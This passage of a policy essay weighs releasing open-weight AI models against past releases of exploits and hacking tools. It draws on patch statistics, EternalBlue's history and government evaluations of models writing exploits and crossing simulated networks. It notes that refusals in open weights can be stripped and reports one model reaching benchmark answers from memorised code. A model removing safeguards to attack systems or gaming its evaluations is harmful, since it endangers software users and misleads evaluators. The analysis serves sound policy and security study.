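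Mythos Preview also seems to have missed some flaws. In October 2026, Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reported that a newer Anthropic model had found flaws in Google's Chrome browser, to which Google assigned 62 identifiers. Google had patched them all by Chrome 156. Defenders acted first because they learned the results of a model that attackers did not yet have. An immediate open release would have removed that lead.

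### New code and old devices

The supply of flaws can run out only if no new ones are added. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), summarising Garfinkel and Dafoe, states that the number of flaws is finite for any system whose code doesn't change. Most software in use does change. Of the 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD during Ozment and Schechter's study, 53 had entered the code after the study began.

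Suppose new features add 20 flaws a month to Inkwell, and each month its maker finds and fixes a fifth of the open flaws. The number of open flaws falls to 100 and stays there, because the maker is then fixing 20 a month and adding 20 a month. But if the maker also runs a model over each update before shipping it and catches 95% of the new flaws, only one a month reaches users, and the number of open flaws settles at about five.

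Checking code before release therefore supports the depletion argument more than any one-off search of old code does. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise argue that defenders will gain a decisive long-run advantage only if they find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. An attacker with the same model can't check the code before release because only the maker sees it then, although outsiders can often watch open-source software being developed.

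Old devices raise a separate problem, because fixes never reach them. Suppose three in ten of the machines that run Inkwell are old printers that never receive updates. All 20 of the attacker's flaws still work on those printers, compared with one on an up-to-date machine, so the average over all machines is 6.7 working flaws. Publishing fixes can even put the old printers at greater risk, since attackers learn from each fix about a flaw that they might never have found. Rescorla noted that this harm, his C_pub, would shrink if more machines patched themselves automatically, which would make disclosure more attractive, but it doesn't shrink for a device that nobody can update.

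### Counting what models have found

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. In practice, someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and release it.

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, an early test of repairing flaws as well as finding them. The finalists built automated systems that had to find and repair flaws planted in real open-source programs, without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Automated systems can evidently write many repairs, at least in a contest where no maintainer has to accept them. In the same month Google announced the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, its flaw-hunting agent. Google counted the flaws itself and withheld the details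 until fixes were available.

The number of flaws found rose sharply in 2026. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April, selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source projects. On 22 May the company reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the real effect to be at least five times as large. Neither total comes with a matching number of fixes.

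Anthropic has published more about the open-source part. By May the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real, and 1,094 (62%) to be both real and high or critical in severity.

The count of fixes is much smaller. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) copied the company's totals on 23 May and noted that "disclosed" meant reported to a project's maintainers, not made public. Anthropic (2026) updated the totals in November. The table lists them alongside the browser results.

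| Software searched | Flaws | Fixed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 271 found | 271 | Mozilla, as Anthropic relates |
| Chrome, with the newer model | 62 identifiers assigned | 62 | Google and Anthropic, as Kumari relates |
| 281 open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 | Anthropic, as Coopersmith relates |
| 680 open-source projects, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 629 | Anthropic |

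Between May and November, the share of reported open-source flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. But reports arrived faster than patches, so the number of flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If Inkwell's maker had found 95% of its flaws but fixed only 12% of those, the attacker in the earlier example could expect about 18 of the 20 to work instead of one. An attacker would still have to find these flaws, because Anthropic holds back the details at first. A similarly capable open model would make finding them much easier.

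Timing explains some of the gap. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic says it probably misses some fixes, since maintainers sometimes release a patch without announcing what it repairs. It also acknowledges a real shortage of people to do the work. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 it had reported by May had a patch. The average almost certainly excludes flaws that are still waiting for one.

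### Disagreement over the fixes

Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. Anthropic publishes a ledger of individual findings alongside its totals, but in November VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed there, against the 629 that Anthropic claimed. In September Garrity had found a similar gap, 202 against 421, and wondered whether anyone was reviewing the ledger properly. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by then, so delay may explain much of the difference. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) was harsher, calling Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and rejecting the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

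VulnCheck also compared the 217 with a total of 37,966 findings, which suggests a repair rate of about one in 175. That comparison is probably unfair, because the larger total seems to consist of "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. Many will turn out to be harmless. The 5,087 reports are a better basis for judging repairs, though nobody vetted some of these either, because a few projects asked to receive findings directly.

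Checking reports takes maintainers' time even when there is nothing to fix. According to VulnCheck, the project that maintains curl, a widely used data transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity found that, among flaws assessed by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says that several maintainers are severely short of capacity and that some have asked it to report more slowly because they need time to design patches. Maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people.

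Organisations that own their code patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. Companies used an Anthropic scanning product built on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on reports passed between strangers. Mozilla and Google also fix their own software, and they have paid staff and can send updates straight to users' browsers.

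The depletion argument is therefore strongest for a well-staffed maker that runs a good model on each update before anyone else can, and weakest for volunteer projects and for devices that never receive patches. Publishing a model's weights would let every volunteer project search its own code, including projects that no company has offered to scan, but it would not give them more people to check the results. In its plans for expanding Glasswing, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches installed.

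## How narrow and short-lived released attack tools have been

Critics who contrast models with exploits assume that a released exploit attacks one flaw and stops being useful once a patch is out. The slow repair of open-source flaws suggests that the second assumption is too simple. EternalBlue, one of the most damaging exploits ever to become public, is a good test of that assumption because the patch came out before the exploit became public.

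### EternalBlue, before and after the patch

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote EternalBlue to attack a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker who sent specially crafted messages to a machine could run code on it without its user doing anything. The NSA kept the flaw secret for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody might have stolen the exploit. Microsoft announced the patch in *MS17-010* on 14 March 2017.

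On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. By then the patch had been available for a month.

At first the patches seemed to be enough. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed twelve leaked exploits, of which nine attacked flaws it had already patched and three did not work on any product it still supported. Satter (2017), in *Microsoft says users are protected from alleged NSA malware*, reported that the announcement had calmed fears of havoc across the internet. Ullrich (2017), in *ETERNALBLUE*, explained that the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, was keeping its public alert level at green because a patch existed. He also noticed that Microsoft's March notice had marked all the flaws as "not used in exploits". An administrator deciding which updates were urgent would have had little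 reason to install this one first.

However, attackers had already infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries with one of the leaked tools before the WannaCry worm appeared, according to Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017). WannaCry began spreading on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It used EternalBlue to move between machines, encrypted their files and demanded payment, and it reached more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). The next day Microsoft released emergency patches for Windows XP and other versions it no longer supported. Most users of those versions could not have installed the March patch.

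NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine and spreading through company networks elsewhere. It used EternalBlue against unpatched machines, but it also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. One unpatched computer could therefore be enough to infect patched ones in the same office.

Attackers kept using EternalBlue for years. In May 2019 SC Media reported that the security company ESET was blocking hundreds of thousands of EternalBlue attacks a day, after detections reached a record that spring. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* found that WannaCry accounted for more ransomware detections in 2019 than all other families combined. Blocked attacks did no damage, and some probably came from old copies of the worm still spreading by themselves. But five years after the patch, SANS Internet Storm Center thought thousands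 of computers exposed to the internet probably still lacked it.

EternalBlue was narrow, since it attacked one Windows service and failed on any machine with the patch. It stayed useful only because so many machines never got the patch.

### How long a secret exploit lasts

EternalBlue's five years as a secret were not unusual. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The group, which they called BUSBY to protect its identity, withheld its newest exploits from the study. The Intercept (2017) reported that the full collection held around 230 exploits, about 100 of them for flaws that the software's makers still didn't know about.

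Ablon and Bogart estimated that exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long its exploit would last, though the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

They also estimated how often somebody else found and disclosed the same flaw. This typically happened to 0.9% of the flaws in the collection within 90 days and about 5.7% within a year. Over the whole 14 years the figure was 40%, still well below the two-thirds chance of rediscovery above which disclosure was worthwhile in the earlier example of Rescorla's inequality.

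But RAND measured a slightly different chance from the one Rescorla had in mind. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about adversaries who find them and say nothing. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that two secret collections might overlap more than their figures suggest if both groups search in similar ways. The overlap might also be smaller, they add, because each group needs only a few flaws in any one product. An adversary may also get an exploit without finding the flaw. A Chinese hacking group reportedly began using some of the NSA's tools in March 2016, a year before the leak, probably after coming across a copy.

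The 6.9-year figure is for secret exploits and shouldn't be applied to published ones. A secret exploit works on almost every machine that runs the software until someone discovers the flaw. When an exploit is published, a patch usually exists already, and the exploit loses targets as people install it. Ablon and Bogart describe two kinds of flaw that are exceptions. They call a flaw "immortal" if the maker no longer updates the software. They compare others to zombies, because these flaws can still be exploited in older versions of the software after programmers removed them from newer ones without recognising them as security problems.

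Keeping a stock of secret exploits in working order is expensive, because the owner has to keep finding or buying new ones. RAND estimated in another report that a programme to maintain at least five working cyber weapons would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. Much of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from how long flaws last.

### The first hours and the later years

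A published exploit can do a lot of harm before most defenders have had time to react. In December 2025 attackers used public exploit code for React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, against more than 50 organisations within hours. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, a commentary by Douglas McKee of Rapid7, the company that maintains Metasploit, gives this example but still favours publication. McKee argues that capable attackers will write their own exploits anyway, that defenders need working code to test whether they can detect an attack, and that AI can now turn such code into detection rules within seconds. He offers no measurements, and concedes that publication helps unskilled attackers. Better detection is a real benefit of publishing an exploit, but the argument is harder to apply to a released model, because the model's user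 can ask for a different attack from the one a rule was written to recognise.

Attackers still use flaws long after these first hours, according to official figures. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, and requires US federal civilian agencies to fix them. heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* reports that the catalogue gained 245 entries that year, for a total of 1,484. SecurityWeek reports that 94 of the new entries were flaws disclosed in 2024 or earlier, and that the oldest was a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007. The security company Cyble, which made that count, found 60 to 70 older flaws among the entries added in each of the two previous years. The count slightly overstates how many flaws were old, because it includes any disclosed at the end of 2024 and added a few weeks later.

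CISA has added flaws faster in 2026. Everywan counted 201 new entries by 27 August, a pace of about 307 a year. A 2 June notice in CISA's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026) added a 2022 Linux flaw because of evidence of active exploitation. Five of the seven flaws CISA added on 20 May were much older, dating from 2008 to 2010, according to GajShield's published list.

One of those five is the flaw behind Conficker, a worm that began spreading in 2008, as Patch Day Alert's *CISA just gave the Conficker bug a 2026 deadline* notes. Microsoft had patched the flaw in October of that year. Ablon and Bogart cite a finding that nearly a million machines still had the worm six years later. An exploit for the same flaw was among the NSA tools that leaked in 2017. CISA listed the flaw more than seventeen years after the patch, though Patch Day Alert warned that one batch of old flaws might be a cluster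 rather than a trend.

CISA's catalogue includes only flaws that have a public identifier, as runZero's *KEVology* explains. The date of an entry is not when attacks began, and the entry doesn't show how many machines attackers reached or whether they used published code. Still, the old entries support the earlier point that a model could stay useful to attackers even if it could exploit only known flaws.

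### From a single exploit to a fuzzer

EternalBlue is among the narrower attack tools that people have released. The table lists five kinds of tool, starting with the one most closely tied to a particular flaw.

| Tool | What it contains | What makes it less useful | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exploit, such as EternalBlue | An attack on one flaw | Installing one patch | Choose targets and decide what to do once inside |
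| Scanner, such as SATAN | Tests for a list of known weaknesses | Fixing the weaknesses on the list | Break in |
| Attack framework, such as Metasploit | Many exploits and the parts they share | Patches, until contributors add new exploits | Choose and configure an exploit, or write one |
| Mimikatz | A method of extracting sign-in secrets from Windows | Changing how Windows handles those secrets | Gain control of a first machine |
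| Fuzzer, such as AFL | A search procedure tied to no particular flaw | Fixing the flaws that it is able to reach | Judge the crashes and write exploits |

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, in 1995. It probed the machines on a network for known weaknesses and faulty settings. This alarmed people because an intruder could run it on somebody else's network as easily as an administrator could run it on their own. But it only reported the problems it found, and an intruder still had to know how to exploit them.

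The Metasploit framework, which H. D. Moore started in 2003, keeps the exploit separate from the code that runs once the exploit has worked, so someone who writes a new exploit can reuse everything else. Each exploit loses targets as patches spread, but the framework stays useful as long as people keep adding to it. In early 2018 the researcher Sean Dillon reworked several of the leaked NSA exploits to attack every version of Windows since Windows 2000, and contributed them to Metasploit. The leaked tools therefore worked on more versions of Windows after their release, although machines with Microsoft's patch were still safe from them.

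Mimikatz exploits a design decision in Windows rather than a programming mistake. Windows kept encrypted passwords in memory, together with the key to decrypt them, so that people would not have to type their passwords repeatedly. Anyone who already controlled the machine could read both, then log in elsewhere as its users. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, reported this to Microsoft in 2011. Microsoft replied that an attacker would first have to compromise the machine, and Delpy released Mimikatz in May. That year, intruders used it at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites.

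Microsoft could not remove this weakness with a one-line patch like Inkwell's, because other features relied on the stored secrets. Over several years it stopped keeping readable passwords by default and offered a way to isolate the remaining secrets from the rest of the system. The release of Mimikatz helped attackers throughout that time, but also demonstrated a problem that Microsoft had at first dismissed.

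AFL, a fuzzer that Michał Zalewski released in 2013, makes small random changes to a few valid inputs and records which parts of a program each new input causes to run. If an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and changes it further, so the search gradually gets deeper into the program. AFL can find flaws in programs written long after its release, though it has diminishing returns on any one program. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzers and people who read code often find different flaws, and they suggest that writers of secret exploits look in the most complicated parts of a program, where fuzzers have more trouble.

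Security researchers have also released attack tools that learn. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* describes one from Endgame, a company that later joined Elastic. The program used trial-and-error training to alter malicious software until a detector no longer recognised it. Endgame published the best defence it knew of alongside the program, and judged that attackers had easier ways to avoid detection. Its researchers say they tried not to release tools that made attacks easy. Some tools were therefore released only after their developers had judged them safe enough, so the record of released tools is a less reliable guide to what happens when a developer publishes something more dangerous.

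### The work left to skilled people

Given this history, advocates of openness can reply that anyone who objects to releasing models because they outlast patches and find new flaws should also have objected to releasing AFL. On this view, models should be compared with fuzzers and frameworks, which are among the kinds of tool whose publication Cable and Black defended. This is a sound reply to anyone who claims that a model is the first released tool that a patch can't disable.

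It works less well against the rest of the objection, because fuzzers and frameworks automated only parts of an attack. Suppose an attacker in 2016 used AFL on Inkwell. Someone would still have to search the crashes for one that offered control of the machine and write an exploit for it. Even BUSBY's specialists took a median of 22 days over this step, and although they finished 71% of their exploits within a month, one took 955 days. Metasploit could then supply the surrounding code, but an operator would still have to choose which offices to attack.

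The operator would also have to adapt. Ablon and Bogart describe exploits that worked in the laboratory but failed in use because the target's network was congested or its machines had different settings. A skilled operator might work out the cause and try again at night, when the network was quieter, while an unskilled one might give up.

Few people could do all of this well. Experts whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed estimated that there were 300 to 3,000 top-tier researchers worldwide, who could write high-quality, reliable exploits. Anybody could download AFL and Metasploit, but doing so didn't give them that skill. The shortage of skill limited how much harm the tools could do, and a model that can judge crashes, write exploits and adapt them would weaken this limit. WannaCry needed no operator, but it could not write a new exploit when it reached a patched computer. Researchers have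 since built an experimental worm that uses a model to compose its own attacks.

Defenders are short of skill too, as the backlog of reports to open-source projects shows, so a model that supplies it could also help them. The comparison with AFL cannot show which side would gain more. Software makers benefited from fuzzers partly because they already employed people who understood their code and could fix it. Many attackers had no such experts, and a model could make up for that.

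DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was an early attempt to automate more of the work. In its final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help. Each received programs it had never seen, in the compiled form that machines run rather than as source code. It had to find flaws in them, prove that it could exploit its rivals' copies, and repair its own copies without breaking them. The systems typically combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, a technique that treats an input as an unknown and solves for values that make the program follow a particular path. Symbolic execution can get past checks that random changes would almost never satisfy, such as a test for one exact number.

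Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, won the Grand Challenge's $2 million first prize, then finished last against human teams in a contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The Grand Challenge was also much simpler than real hacking. Its organisers wrote the programs themselves and ran them on a special operating system that accepted only seven kinds of request from a program, where Linux accepts hundreds. The competing systems did not have to choose a victim or find their way through an unfamiliar office network.

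Shellphish, a team that began at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third with a system called Mechanical Phish, which used AFL for part of its search. The team then published the code. This may be the closest anyone came, before capable language models, to openly releasing a system that could find and exploit new flaws on its own. But the team had built the complete system for the contest's special operating system, so its release is weak evidence about what would happen if someone released one that works on ordinary software.

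## What tests show about open models finding and exploiting flaws

The leading open-weight models can attack ordinary software, which Mechanical Phish could not. Government institutes, security companies and AI developers have measured how well such models find and exploit flaws. The results depend heavily on how much the testers tell the model in advance.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) reported that GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given a public description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions. The open models tested did not exploit any. By October 2026, however, an open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, had written working browser exploits and, in sessions with human researchers, found flaws that nobody had reported.

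### Reproducing a flaw, exploiting it and crossing a network

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw. It has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects. In each task, the model gets a short description of a flaw and the project's source code from before the flaw was patched, and has to produce an input that triggers it. For Inkwell, the model might be told that long document names overflow the memory set aside for them, and it would succeed by producing a document whose name crashes the program. The model doesn't have to discover that the flaw exists or turn the crash into control of the machine.

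ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests that later step on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the benchmark and describes it in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 flags per flaw, for steps that range from reaching the flawed code and crashing it to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the share of all flags earned, so a model can score quite well without completing any exploit.

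The model has the patch, so it is in a similar position to an attacker just after a software maker publishes a fix. That attacker could compare the old and new versions of Inkwell, notice the added length check and attack the four thousand offices that haven't updated. A good score is therefore evidence that a model stays useful to attackers after any one patch, but much weaker evidence that it can find new flaws.

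The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find their way around a network, which neither benchmark requires. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. In a range called The Last Ones, the model begins with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. To get far, a model has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and try something else when an approach fails. But the designers planted the weaknesses and made sure they formed a route through the network.

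### Four to seven months behind

The estimate of the open-weight lag that Commey cites comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI compared open and closed models on The Last Ones and on 70 narrower tasks, which ranged from ones suitable for technically minded novices to ones for specialists with ten years' experience. For each open model, AISI looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results and measured the time between their releases.

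GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has few ranges. It also cautioned that the estimate could not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

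On the range, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill needed for the next step or had lost track of a long task. The security company Irregular found the same pattern in its own tests. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model handled difficult single problems, including custom exploits, but completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It often got through the early stages and then failed to build on them.

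The open models were also cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices:

| Cost, as AISI calculated it | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | $85, Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $46, GLM-5.2 |
| The same run | $85, Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | $15.17, Opus 4.6 | $6.12, GLM-5.2 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | $12.50, Opus 4.5 | $0.28, DeepSeek V4-Pro |

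These prices are per run, not per successful attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro's run was by far the cheapest, but the model didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for hacking even when it was new. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed from the advertised ones. Someone who hosts a model privately to avoid monitoring has to pay for whole machines, even when they are idle.

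CAISI reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2 by another method. It combined the results of several benchmarks into one ability score, much as examiners compare students who have sat different papers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model that solved a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 on this scale, which agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks. But it was far behind the best closed models of the time at writing exploits. It earned 21.4% of the flags on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

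CAISI tested the closed models in that comparison with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full capability. An attacker would usually face those safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in another CAISI test, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks, and anyone who runs the weights can remove the remaining refusals. For an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the open model may be more useful even though it scores lower.

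A month after GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced another open model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports an ExploitBench score of 32% for Kimi K3, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 didn't reach the benchmark's top level, running code of its choice, for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of them on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest closed models.

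But Kimi K3 also completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once somebody had directed it to and given it a way into the network. Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. If it were 10%, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one. Low reliability is therefore much less of an obstacle to a criminal who will accept any victim than to a spy who needs a particular one.

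### GLM-5.3 and the top of the ladder

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives the following scores, which are Z.AI's own. ExploitGym is another set of exploit-writing tasks, 869 in total, with a limit here of six hours each. Fable 5 is a closed Anthropic model.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 solved |
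| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 solved |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 solved |
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 solved |

The four models score within eight percentage points of each other on CyberGym, with GLM-5.3 highest. On ExploitGym, Fable 5 solved almost twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3 and six times as many as GLM-5.2. CyberGym has become too easy to measure differences between the leading models, so when an open model outscores a closed one on it, that is weak evidence of which is more dangerous.

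Other testers have since confirmed that GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits than its predecessor. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability was more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI described it in September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Other testers have not confirmed the exact scores that Z.AI reported on CyberGym and ExploitGym.

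Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and tested the model themselves. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in their ExploitBench tests GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so on this one measure an open model matched it about five months later, and the jump that AISI had declined to extrapolate from had reached open-weight models. Anthropic and Z.AI both had reason to rate GLM-5.3 highly, since Anthropic has an interest in portraying open rivals as dangerous and Z.AI has an interest in portraying its model as capable.

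The same tests included work on software with no prepared solutions. In one session with researchers, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. In another test, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, used public information about two known flaws, one of them a recent Chrome flaw, to combine them into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40. BUSBY's specialists took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, though they worked on different flaws and needed reliable results.

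These sessions are direct evidence that an open model can find new flaws, but the people working with the model were security researchers. They may have chosen promising targets, recognised good leads or stopped the model from spending hours on bad ones, and the results don't separate their contribution from the model's.

Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits all the gains to post-training, in which a developer trains a finished base model on particular kinds of task. If post-training alone could more than double a model's score for writing exploits, then tests on release day don't measure how capable the published weights could become, which makes it harder to judge a release in advance. A professional team with enough computing power might train an older open model in the same way.

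### Whether small models could do what Mythos Preview did

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix flaws, argued within days of the Mythos Preview announcement that much of the capability was already public. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One of these flaws was a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. Like Inkwell's, it involves copying data into a space too small for it. All eight models spotted it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

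Fort gave the models the single FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, told them that it handled data from the network and that the length of that data came from the sender, and asked for a security assessment. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received detailed context and hints. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with Mythos Preview, which had to find the function in the whole operating system. Fort had acknowledged that his experiments did not test autonomous discovery across an entire codebase.

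Open models had more mixed results on a harder example, the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had also publicised. The flaw depends on how very large numbers wrap around when a program compares them. GPT-OSS-120b produced the full chain of reasoning and suggested roughly the fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 was partly successful, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as secure.

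After publication, a reader asked how the models would judge a patched version of the FreeBSD function, so Fort ran six models on it three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised every time that the code was safe. In 12 of the 18 runs, the models reported a flaw that was no longer there. This makes their perfect score on the original function less impressive, since a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored just as well.

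False alarms matter far more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose Inkwell has 10,000 functions and only one is flawed. A model that always detects the flaw, but wrongly flags 5% of the safe functions, would produce about 500 false alarms along with the one real finding. A person or another program would then have to sort them. CyberGym's creators faced similar sorting when they looked beyond their known flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on the model's benchmarks, reports that they collected 759 crashes in patched software across 60 projects, and that manual checking reduced these to nine confirmed zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes.

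Fort answers that software around the model should do this sorting. A well-designed system can divide a program into functions, send each to a cheap model, and run further checks on the suspicious ones. AISLE runs a system of this kind, and maintainers of OpenSSL and curl have accepted flaws that it found. In a discussion of the same essay on LessWrong, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort asked readers not to confuse his "toy experiments" on tiny models with that record. The record is stronger evidence than the experiments, but it is evidence for AISLE's whole system, which has used a range of models, including Anthropic's. It shows that defenders with the expertise to build such a system didn't need Mythos Preview to find serious flaws. An ordinary attacker who downloads a small model doesn't get the system or the expertise with it.

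The surrounding software also affects benchmark scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on CAISI's own version of ExploitBench, but about 24% in both Z.AI's tests and the joint assessment. Time limits had a larger effect in Z.AI's ExploitGym results. When the limit rose from two hours per task to six, the number of tasks solved rose from 36 to 70 for Kimi K3 and from 105 to 130 for GLM-5.3. Rankings therefore partly reflect how testers ran the models, and a published score may be well below what a patient attacker could achieve.

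Fort found a clearer gap between the small models and Mythos Preview in exploiting flaws than in spotting them. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker deliver only about 304 at a time. Mythos Preview had split its attack across 15 separate requests. None of the small models proposed this, though several proposed other ways round the limit that Fort found plausible but didn't test. In April 2026, then, cheap open models could do a fair part of what a defender needs, which is to recognise and repair flaws, but much less of what an attacker needs. That difference would have been a good argument for open release if it had lasted, but GLM-5.3's exploits suggest that it lasted only a few months.

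Even when a model searches code by itself, it may be relying on memory rather than discovering flaws. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports Irregular's finding that code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of its successful attempts to find flaws in open-source programs. A model that saw a program during training may also have seen its later repair, so it could do well on old flaws and poorly on new code. Memory would still help an attacker against machines that lack old patches, so this result casts more doubt on the claim that models find new flaws than on the claim that they stay useful to attackers.

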